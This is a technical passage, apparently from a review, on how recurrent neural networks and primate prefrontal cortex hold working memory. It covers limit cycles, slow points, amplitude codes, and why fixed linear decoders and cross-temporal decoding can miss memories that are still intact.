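An outward push of 0.05 from the limit cycle then leaves the state about 0.24 radians behind in phase, even after the amplitude has recovered. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to separate the effect on amplitude from the effect on phase. States on the same *isochron* share a phase and eventually move in step, so only a push along an isochron leaves the timing unchanged. A *phase response* function gives the phase shift that a small push causes at each point of the cycle.

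### Decoding elapsed time

Brain recordings don't reveal the connection weights, and researchers can rarely push the brain's state in a chosen direction, so they have to rely on the recorded activity. Cueva, Saez and colleagues compare three possibilities in *Low dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*: activity that settles at fixed points, activity that moves through many dimensions, and activity that changes slowly along a few dimensions.

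The first test is whether a decoder can distinguish two moments of the delay. The recordings were divided into 100-millisecond bins, and a separate classifier was trained for every pair of bins. If the activity stays at a fixed point, only noise differs between bins, so the classifiers should be correct about half the time. They should do better if the activity changes in a similar way on each trial.

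The second measurement is cumulative dimensionality, the number of dimensions that the trajectory has covered so far. It rises steadily in the high-dimensional network that Cueva and colleagues simulated. When activity settles or changes along a line, dimensionality rises at first and then levels off. The two measurements together can distinguish all three cases, whereas decoding time alone can't distinguish change along a line from a high-dimensional trajectory.

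Cueva and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys performing four tasks. In one, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, time was easy to decode for the first half-second and then almost impossible, which looked like fixed-point activity. Noise alone couldn't explain the failure, because the same recordings still showed whether the monkey would get a reward.

In a second task, monkeys compared the frequencies of two vibrations separated by a delay of 3 or 6 seconds. Moments within half a second of each other were again nearly indistinguishable, but moments more than a second apart could be distinguished. The activity in the first task could have been drifting just as slowly, with a delay too short for the drift to show. Time was easier to decode in two further tasks, where the monkeys had to judge durations.

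Most of the timing information came from neurons' firing rates steadily rising or falling. When Cueva and colleagues subtracted a straight line from each neuron's average activity, the accuracy of the timing estimates fell to near chance. The same happened in recurrent networks they trained on the tasks, but not in the high-dimensional network. In all four tasks, the dimensionality of the recorded activity grew quickly for about 500 milliseconds and then slowly or not at all.

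Their network for the vibration task stored the first frequency only at fixed points unless it also had to predict when the second vibration would come. The task is similar to Ichikawa and Kaneko's, though the monkeys felt only seven frequencies. The result is consistent with the claim that a small set of frequencies favours fixed points.

Time decoding can fail to detect an oscillation. If the first signal starts at a random phase, as in Ichikawa and Kaneko's task, the state can be anywhere on its loop at any given moment. Across trials, the angles then have the same spread early and late in the delay, although the state moves on every trial. In a simulated network, the researcher can avoid this by starting all the signals at the same phase. Low dimensionality doesn't rule out an oscillation either, because a circle occupies only two dimensions.

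### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Fixed and slow points | Long after the delay | Growth rates during the delay | Lasting effects of small pushes | Can time be decoded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point attractor, one per item | A stable point for each item | Separate points | All negative | None | No |
| Line attractor | A line of fixed points | Separate points on the line | One zero | A changed value | No |
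| Slow-point manifold | Small q over a region | Usually one or a few points | One or more near zero | A changed value or timing | Yes, if the drift exceeds the noise |
| Limit cycle, one per item | Often an unstable point inside the loop | Separate loops | One zero, the others negative | Changed timing | Yes, within one turn |
| Fading oscillation | Often a point at the centre | One shared loop or point | Two near zero | Changed timing and amplitude | Yes, if the starting phase is fixed |

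The entries describe ideal cases and assume that any initial transient has ended, apart from the slow motion that holds the memory. A researcher who uses only the activity and responses to pushes within a trial of ordinary length cannot tell some mechanisms apart.

A line attractor is hard to distinguish from a slow manifold if drift along the manifold is slow enough. Over a delay T, drift at speed v moves the stored value by vT, while noise of strength σ moves it by about σ√T. With σ = 0.01 and T = 30, the two are equal when v is about 0.002, or q = v²/2 is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Much slower drift can't be distinguished from noise in a single trial. Averaging 100 trials would reveal drift ten times slower, but some drift will always be too slow to detect. The same limit applies to distinguishing a point attractor from a sufficiently slow, strongly attracting region around a point that isn't quite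 fixed.

Slow points and a limit cycle can also produce similar activity throughout the trial if the network's state covers only part of the cycle. With either mechanism, a push across the path shrinks over time, and a push along it changes the time of the response. Kurtkaya and colleagues could tell the two apart because their maps included states that the network never reached during the trial.

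An oscillation that will eventually fade can look like one that keeps its amplitude permanently. In the worked example, the difference between the two stored amplitudes is still growing when the delay ends. The same growth could occur if the network's states were still approaching two separate limit cycles of slightly different sizes. Only a longer run, or a calculation for states outside the trial, can show whether the two oscillations will merge.

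### Networks whose fixed points keep moving or need noise

The tests can also mislead when the researcher has switched off or held constant something the network normally depends on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a process that jumps at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for three output symbols. The networks received random noise at every step. One might expect them to form one point attractor for each hidden state.

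Without noise, every trajectory ended at the same fixed point. With noise, the activity travelled in one direction around a closed orbit, which grew as the noise variance increased. The activity moved slowly through some regions, each of which favoured a particular output, and quickly between them. A long delay without input would have suggested that the network had only one state.

Torre and colleagues started many short runs from each location with the noise on and measured how many steps passed before the favoured output changed. The change took more than eight steps in the slow regions, fewer than two in the fast ones, and two to eight in the "kick-zones" between them. In the kick-zones, the Jacobian had a few growing directions. Different noise sent trajectories from a slow region along different paths, but it had little effect on trajectories that had already begun to cross.

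The researchers then traced the crossings to particular units. In a network that imitated two hidden states, a different group of three units started the crossings in each direction. Silencing these units kept the network's activity in its current region, and doubling their output made the network's activity overshoot the next region. Interventions on other units left the switching intact. These results are stronger evidence than the shape of the orbit because they show what makes the network switch states.

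The Continuous Thought Machine has the opposite complication because its fixed point moves. The version Hannagan studied has 4,096 units and updates them 50 times for each image. It also keeps a running average of how strongly selected pairs of units are active together. This average determines both the network's answer and the part of the image it attends to next.

Hannagan held the average and the recent history of the units constant, then ran the update repeatedly to see whether the activity settled. It settled in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, always at an attracting point. To look for other attracting points, Hannagan restarted the network 3,456 times from random states or states from other images, and every run reached the same point as the original state.

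In normal operation, the running average changes at every step and the fixed point moves with it. The activity follows one step behind, at an average distance of 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. This motion produces a wave of activity across the units. The Jacobian also has a strong feedforward structure, but a unit's position in that chain did not predict when it was most active (correlation −0.08), so the wave is probably not a signal passing along the chain.

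In a further experiment, Hannagan froze the activity after step 4 but let the average keep accumulating, and accuracy at the last step fell from 73 to 28 per cent. In another, the average received the same states in random order, and final accuracy hardly changed. The network therefore needs varied states, but not in any particular order, so the path doesn't store information the way a sequence or an oscillation can.

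The study covers one trained image classifier whose image features remain available at every step, so it doesn't test memory across a delay without input. It shows why researchers must decide what counts as the hidden state before applying any of these tests. The activity alone has one attracting point at each step, but the running average also carries information forward, so a complete long-run test would have to let both change.

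## What the difference means for reading a hidden state as memory

To find out what a network remembers, researchers often fit a *decoder*, or probe, a separate model that predicts a past input from the hidden state. Most decoders are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the units' activities. A decoder fitted at one moment of the delay works at any other if the state rests at a fixed point. But if the state keeps moving, that decoder can fail at other moments, or even predict the opposite input, while the memory is intact.

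### Two ways to miss an intact memory

Suppose that a network holds two stimuli as opposite states, +v and −v, which rotate together in a plane at a rate ω. A decoder fitted at one moment uses v itself as its weights. After a further time Δt, the state has turned through an angle ωΔt, and the decoder's output is

signal = ±|v|² cos(ωΔt)

The table gives the result when v has length 1, ω is 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects each direction.

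| Time since fitting | Signal for +v | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98 per cent |
| 2.1 | 0.5 | 84 per cent |
| 3.1 (quarter turn) | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 4.2 | −0.5 | 16 per cent |
| 6.3 (half turn) | −1 | 2 per cent |

The two states stay the same distance apart throughout, so a new decoder fitted at any of these times would be right 98 per cent of the time. After a quarter turn the old decoder is right 50 per cent of the time, the same as if the network had lost the stimulus information. After half a turn it is almost always wrong, which is impossible without information about the stimulus, so accuracy far below chance is a sign of memory.

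A linear decoder can't recover a quantity that the network stores as the radius r of a circle if the angle θ is uniformly random. The state is then x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. Any weighted sum of x and y averages to zero for every value of r, so the best linear decoder predicts the average radius every time. Refitting it at another moment doesn't help. A decoder that squares the activities first can recover r, because x² + y² = r².

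The amplitude code in Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks resembles this circle. A linear decoder might still recover some information about the frequency from all 256 units, for instance if a larger oscillation also shifts some units' average activity. But if it failed, that wouldn't show that the network no longer stored the frequency.

A linear decoder that partly succeeds can mislead just as much. If r is either 1 or 2, a linear classifier can output 2 whenever x is above 1 and output 1 otherwise. It is right every time when r is 1 and a third of the time when r is 2, or 67 per cent overall. A researcher might conclude that the memory is weak, even though the squared decoder would make no errors.

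*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that how much a decoder recovers depends on the kinds of function it can use. In one example, two rarely active quantities share a single dimension. The best linear decoder accounts for only half the variance of each, while a decoder with a ReLU gets close to all of it as the quantities become rarer. If both quantities are positive or zero and the state is their difference, a positive state nearly always comes from one quantity and a negative state from the other, so the ReLU can keep one sign and discard the other.

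More flexible decoders have the opposite weakness, because they can succeed even when the information is hard to extract. In a noiseless simulation, the state at the end of the delay may determine almost everything about the first signal, including its irrelevant starting phase, and a large enough decoder could learn to recover any of it. Its success would show only that the information had survived in the state.

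### Cross-temporal decoding

*Cross-temporal decoding* measures how well a decoder fitted at one time works at others. Researchers divide each trial into short time bins, fit a decoder in each bin and test it in all of them, using separate trials for fitting and testing. The accuracies form a square grid with fitting time on one axis and testing time on the other, so the two times match along the diagonal.

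A stable code produces a solid block of high accuracy. A code that keeps changing and never returns to an earlier pattern produces high accuracy only in a ridge along the diagonal, and the ridge is narrower when the code changes faster. The rotating pair of states would produce stripes parallel to the diagonal, with decoders almost always right in one stripe and almost always wrong in the next.

In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) recorded from four animals that had to remember a location and later look towards it. The code changed while the animals were encoding the location (a ridge), then became stable late in the delay (a block). Even as it changed, the distances between the activity patterns for different locations stayed about the same. A rotation would have this effect, because it moves every pattern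 without changing the distances between them.

The decoder that gives the opposite answer also has a counterpart in real neurons. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in recordings from four prefrontal regions, neurons' preferences for locations reversed between the cue and the delay. This alone doesn't mean that the activity rotated, because a single switch between two stable patterns would also reverse the preferences.

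New input can also change the code. In *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* (2019), two monkeys had to remember a target during a one-second delay, ignore a distractor at another location, and keep remembering the target during another one-second delay. The distractor changed the code for the target in the lateral prefrontal cortex, so decoders trained on activity from the first delay worked poorly on activity from the second.

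When the way neurons encode a memory changes during a trial, a researcher can fit a new decoder for every time bin. The brain area that receives the activity may not be able to do the same. The review *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (2021) points out that this area would have to track how each neuron's meaning changed during the trial. Trained networks have a similar constraint because their readout weights are fixed.

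### Fixed readouts of moving activity

A fixed readout can nevertheless give a constant output from moving activity if the changes in different units cancel. Three units are enough:

dx₁/dt = −0.013x₁ − 0.282x₂ + 0.295x₃

dx₂/dt = 0.295x₁ − 0.013x₂ − 0.282x₃

dx₃/dt = −0.282x₁ + 0.295x₂ − 0.013x₃

The coefficients in each column add up to zero, so the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ never changes. The differences between the units oscillate with a period of about 12.6 and fade with a time constant of about 50. If a pulse sets the first unit to 3 and leaves the others at 0, half a period later the activities are about −0.76, 1.88 and 1.88, which still add up to 3.

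Druckmann and Chklovskii (2012), in *Neuronal Circuits Underlying Persistent Representations Despite Time Varying Activity*, derived the general condition for this cancellation. For one stored value, with readout weights c, it is

c_i = Σ_j c_j J_ji

Here J_ji is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. As unit i's activity decays, the unit drives others just enough to replace its lost contribution to the readout. Activities can change under this condition only if there are more units than stored quantities, because otherwise no unit can compensate for another.

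In one of Druckmann and Chklovskii's networks, activity kept oscillating for more than 30 times the decay time of a single unit, while the readout of a two-dimensional stimulus stayed constant. They describe such networks as a generalisation of the line attractor, and the networks have the same fine-tuning problem. The oscillation does not help store the value, unlike the oscillation in Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks.

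Cross-temporal decoding could easily miss the stable sum. Suppose the two stimuli are pulses of +3 and −3 to the first unit. Immediately afterwards the other two units are silent, so a decoder fitted then, if it treats noise in all units alike, will use only the first. Half a period later that unit has changed sign and the decoder gives the wrong answer, although the sum is still +3 or −3. A better test is to fit one decoder to states from all times together, which would find the sum in the three-unit network but nothing in the rotating pair.

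Analyses of this kind have found stable directions in prefrontal cortex activity. *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics* (Murray et al., 2017) reports that individual neurons' activity changed strongly during the delay, but the population still represented the remembered stimulus stably. In the distractor experiment, the monkeys' neural activity also had a set of directions in which the target's code was the same before and after the distractor.

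However, a stable direction does not prove that a network has an attractor. The feedforward chain described earlier also has a nearly constant sum, but only until the pulse reaches the end. A changing code does not rule out an attractor either, since the attractor networks that Stroud and colleagues optimised had changing codes.

### One input, several directions

So far the network has had to store only one item. If a new input arrives at every step, a changing code is more useful, because two inputs stored along the same direction would add together.

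Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* using the *k-delay task*, in which the network must output each input k steps after receiving it. With k = 3, the network has to carry the current input and the three before it. Most of their networks had only two units, so they had to store more inputs than they had dimensions.

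In a linear network, the hidden state at step t is

h_t = w₀x_t + w₁x_{t−1} + w₂x_{t−2} + …

where w₀ holds the input weights and each later direction comes from applying the recurrent weights once more, w_s = W^s w₀. The same input therefore has a different direction at each age s. A decoder fitted to recognise an input that has just arrived looks along w₀, but one step later the input lies along w₁.

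The trained linear networks rotated and shrank each input at every step, so its successive directions spiralled towards the origin. Sharma and colleagues call this *smooth forgetting*. An input remains partly in the hidden state after the step at which the network must output it. If each step shrank it to 90 per cent of its previous size, for instance, about 35 per cent would remain after ten steps. A probe might then find inputs that the network no longer needs, particularly if few others had arrived since.

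Networks with ReLU units could forget an input abruptly. Once the input was no longer needed, they moved its representation to a region where both units' activities were negative. ReLU set these activities to zero at the next step, so the input had no further effect.

The ReLU on the output also changed where networks kept inputs that were not yet due. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so inputs can lie anywhere in the half of the hidden space where the output before the ReLU is negative without causing errors, provided that few inputs are active at once. When inputs were rare, the trained ReLU networks kept them in this half and moved each one out when it was due. The network's output did not reveal these inputs before they were due, but a decoder with different weights could have found them.

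The geometry also depended on how often inputs arrived. In networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU on the output, the directions for the relevant ages covered about 270 degrees when inputs were rare but only about 90 degrees when they were frequent. The task was the same in both cases, so a decoder's success at other ages can partly reflect the statistics of the training data.

A decoder sometimes fails because the hidden state has lost information. Suppose a two-unit network rotates each input by 60 degrees per step without shrinking it. Two equal inputs of ages 0 and 2 then produce the same state as a single input of that size at age 1, because w₀ + w₂ = w₁. No decoder, however flexible, can distinguish these histories from that state alone.

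Sharma and colleagues also trained two-unit ReLU networks on five inputs of unequal importance. With a delay of one step, the networks kept the three most important inputs and ignored the other two. With longer delays, they eventually kept only the most important one. Remembering an input for part of the delay would not have improved the output, so the networks either kept it for the whole delay or dropped it.

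These results come mainly from very small networks whose inputs were independent from step to step. A network of 100 units with 75 inputs and a delay of two steps used a similar arrangement, which suggests that the arrangement isn't specific to two dimensions. But the task required only copying, and networks that have to combine or compare inputs might arrange them differently.

### Memories that move from place to place

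Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, found directions that depend on age in larger networks with a more demanding task. Their networks received six images in a row and were trained to output whether each one matched the image shown one, two or three steps earlier. The task determined whether the objects had to match in location, category or identity. A pretrained vision network processed the images and passed the result to the recurrent network, which was a simple RNN, a GRU or an LSTM.

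Lei and colleagues considered three ways the networks might keep the images apart. Each position in the sequence could have its own permanent slot, each age could have its own set of directions, or each image could follow its own path.

Decoders fitted when an image appeared worked poorly at later steps, so the networks did not hold images in permanent slots. Decoders fitted to one newly presented image also worked on other newly presented images, wherever they came in the sequence. The networks therefore used a common set of directions for new images and moved each image to other directions over later steps.

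In networks trained on several properties, the original decoders worked better again when the networks had to compare the remembered image with the current one. Its representation had moved part of the way back towards the directions used for new images. This might make the comparison easier, but the decoding results alone can't show that.

The researchers then looked for a rotation that would turn the decoders for one age into those for the next. The rotated decoders were nearly as accurate as newly fitted ones. A rotation fitted to one image also worked for another image of the same age, but not for the same image at a later age.

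The network applies the same rule at every step because its weights are fixed. The same matrix can move information from one set of directions to a second, and from the second to a third, in what may look like two different rotations. The decoders cover only a few of the network's several hundred dimensions, so a rotation fitted to them describes only a small part of what the matrix does.

*Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024) describes such a matrix. In one task, the network receives eight vectors of eight binary numbers each and must then output the whole sequence repeatedly. The trained network's unit activities show no obvious pattern, but a suitable change of coordinates separates the hidden state into eight groups of directions, each holding one vector.

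At every step, each vector moves to the next group, and the vector in the last group returns to the first. The readout always uses the same group and outputs whichever vector is there at that step.

Karuvally and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output. The readout weights identify the directions that affect the output now. Applying the transposed recurrent weights to these directions gives the ones that will affect the output one step later, and each further application adds another step. This method groups directions by when the network will use their contents, and it doesn't require a decoder fitted to past inputs.

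A decoder fitted to one vector would read out the wrong item one step later, because the directions it reads would then hold another vector from the sequence. Its output would still look clear. After eight steps the original vector would be back, so cross-temporal decoding would show a second ridge eight steps from the diagonal.

Karuvally and colleagues trained 20 networks for each setting on four tasks and compared the angles of their eigenvalues with those the theory predicts. For 128-unit networks without a penalty on large weights, the average error was below 0.006 radians on every task. The comparison left out the eigenvalues' sizes, which also affect how long activity lasts. They could not make the comparison in some settings, particularly for 64-unit networks on the copying task, which had to compress their memory. All four tasks were linear and binary, so the clean separation into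 groups may not appear in harder tasks.

### Decodable and used

A decoder can also find information that has no effect on the network's answer. In the networks that Lei and colleagues trained on several properties, decoders could recover properties irrelevant to the current task with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Keeping these properties was reasonable, since the same network had to use them in other tasks.

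Shi and colleagues rank claims about what a network represents by how much evidence they need. A successful probe supports only a claim that needs little evidence. Showing that the network uses the information requires changing that information and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. Measuring the variance along a direction can't replace this test, because Qian and Pehlevan found low-variance directions that have large effects on the output.

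Lei and colleagues ran such a test. When the first image appeared, they pushed the hidden state across the boundary between two of a decoder's answers, then let the network continue with the image it had to compare. The network became much less likely to report a match, so the direction mattered.

After the push, the network more often took no action, the response for steps with nothing to compare. If the push had only replaced one remembered property with another, the network should have reported a non-match more often. The push may have disturbed the network's record of its place in the sequence, or moved the state somewhere it never reaches in normal trials. The result is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it carries only the decoded property.

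One way to carry out the direct test of the amplitude code described earlier is to exchange amplitudes between two trials. Exchanging the entire hidden states would prove nothing, because the state carries everything the network retains and the answers would have to change with it. The exchange must leave the angles in place. In the worked example, a high first frequency leaves an amplitude of 0.27 after a delay of 30, and a low one leaves 0.61:

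| | Trial with high first frequency | Trial with low first frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | Amplitude 0.27, angle θ₁ | Amplitude 0.61, angle θ₂ |
| Amplitudes exchanged | Amplitude 0.61, angle θ₁ | Amplitude 0.27, angle θ₂ |
| Angles exchanged, as a control | Amplitude 0.27, angle θ₂ | Amplitude 0.61, angle θ₁ |

If the network uses the amplitude, swapping the amplitudes should reverse both answers to a second signal of intermediate frequency, and swapping the angles should change neither answer.

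In a network of 256 units, scaling every unit's activity by the same factor could push the state off the surface its trajectories normally follow. A researcher could instead run many low-frequency trials with different starting phases and pick one whose state matches the phase of the high-frequency trial. Copying only that state's position in the plane of the oscillation into the high-frequency trial would leave the other directions unchanged. A short pause before the second signal would then let any mismatch in the fast-decaying directions fade.

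A more demanding test would use intermediate amplitudes with several second frequencies. If the network compares the two frequencies, the amplitude at which its answer changes should fall as the second frequency rises.

Ichikawa and Kaneko's experiments did not include such an exchange, because they disturbed the state randomly. Lei and colleagues used a push based on a similar idea, but it moved the state along a straight line in networks with a different kind of memory, so it can't show whether a network uses the size of an oscillation.

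### Averages, single moments and longer delays

Researchers often average hidden states over the delay to reduce noise. This works well for a stable code, and in the three-unit network it removes the oscillation and leaves the stored value. For the rotating pair, averaging over a delay of 30 leaves only 4 per cent of the signal, because the state points in opposite directions at different times. Averaging over full turns also removes the radius of a circle, which researchers can keep by calculating x² + y² at each moment before averaging.

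Averaging over trials also cancels the oscillations if the starting phase is random.

A decoder fitted at a single time step avoids this cancellation only if the steps are comparable across trials. Suppose the delay varies from 25 to 35 units, as in Ichikawa and Kaneko's training, and a researcher takes the last state of each delay. At a rotation rate of 0.5, those states spread over about 286 degrees. A linear decoder for the rotating pair could use at most 24 per cent of the original signal. Sorting the trials by elapsed time and fitting a decoder for each group would recover the rest.

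Even a perfectly timed reading of the hidden state may misrepresent what the network remembers. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, studied a network that had to recall several items in sequence. The geometry of its states changed during the trial as it retrieved different items. A decoder fitted at one moment could therefore recover one item much more easily than another, although the network still held both.

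One method measures the geometry of the hidden states without a decoder by calculating how far the state would move at each moment if the input had been slightly different. During a delay with no input, this displacement evolves according to the Jacobian along the trajectory, as do the small displacements used to test a network's stability. A large displacement means that similar inputs lead to clearly different states. In an oscillation, though, the displacement includes differences in phase, which may be useless for a task with random starting phases, so the researcher would still have to measure amplitude and phase separately.

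When a delay is longer than in training, a fixed decoder can misclassify stimuli whose amplitudes are still far apart, just as the network can. In the worked example of an amplitude code, suppose a decoder fitted at a delay of 30 uses an amplitude of 0.44, halfway between the two stored values, as its boundary. After about 88 units of time, the smaller oscillation has also grown past 0.44, so the decoder classifies both stimuli as low frequencies. The gap between the amplitudes is now 0.37, slightly larger than the 0.35 at a delay of 30, so a refitted decoder would separate the stimuli at least as well as before.

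To find out how long a network's memory stays useful, a researcher can extend the delay gradually and measure the accuracy of the network, of the original decoder, and of a decoder refitted at each delay. If the network's accuracy falls while the refitted decoder still works, the state still contains the information but the network can no longer use it correctly. If a refitted decoder that can read amplitudes also fails, the differences between the states have probably become too small to distinguish from the noise.
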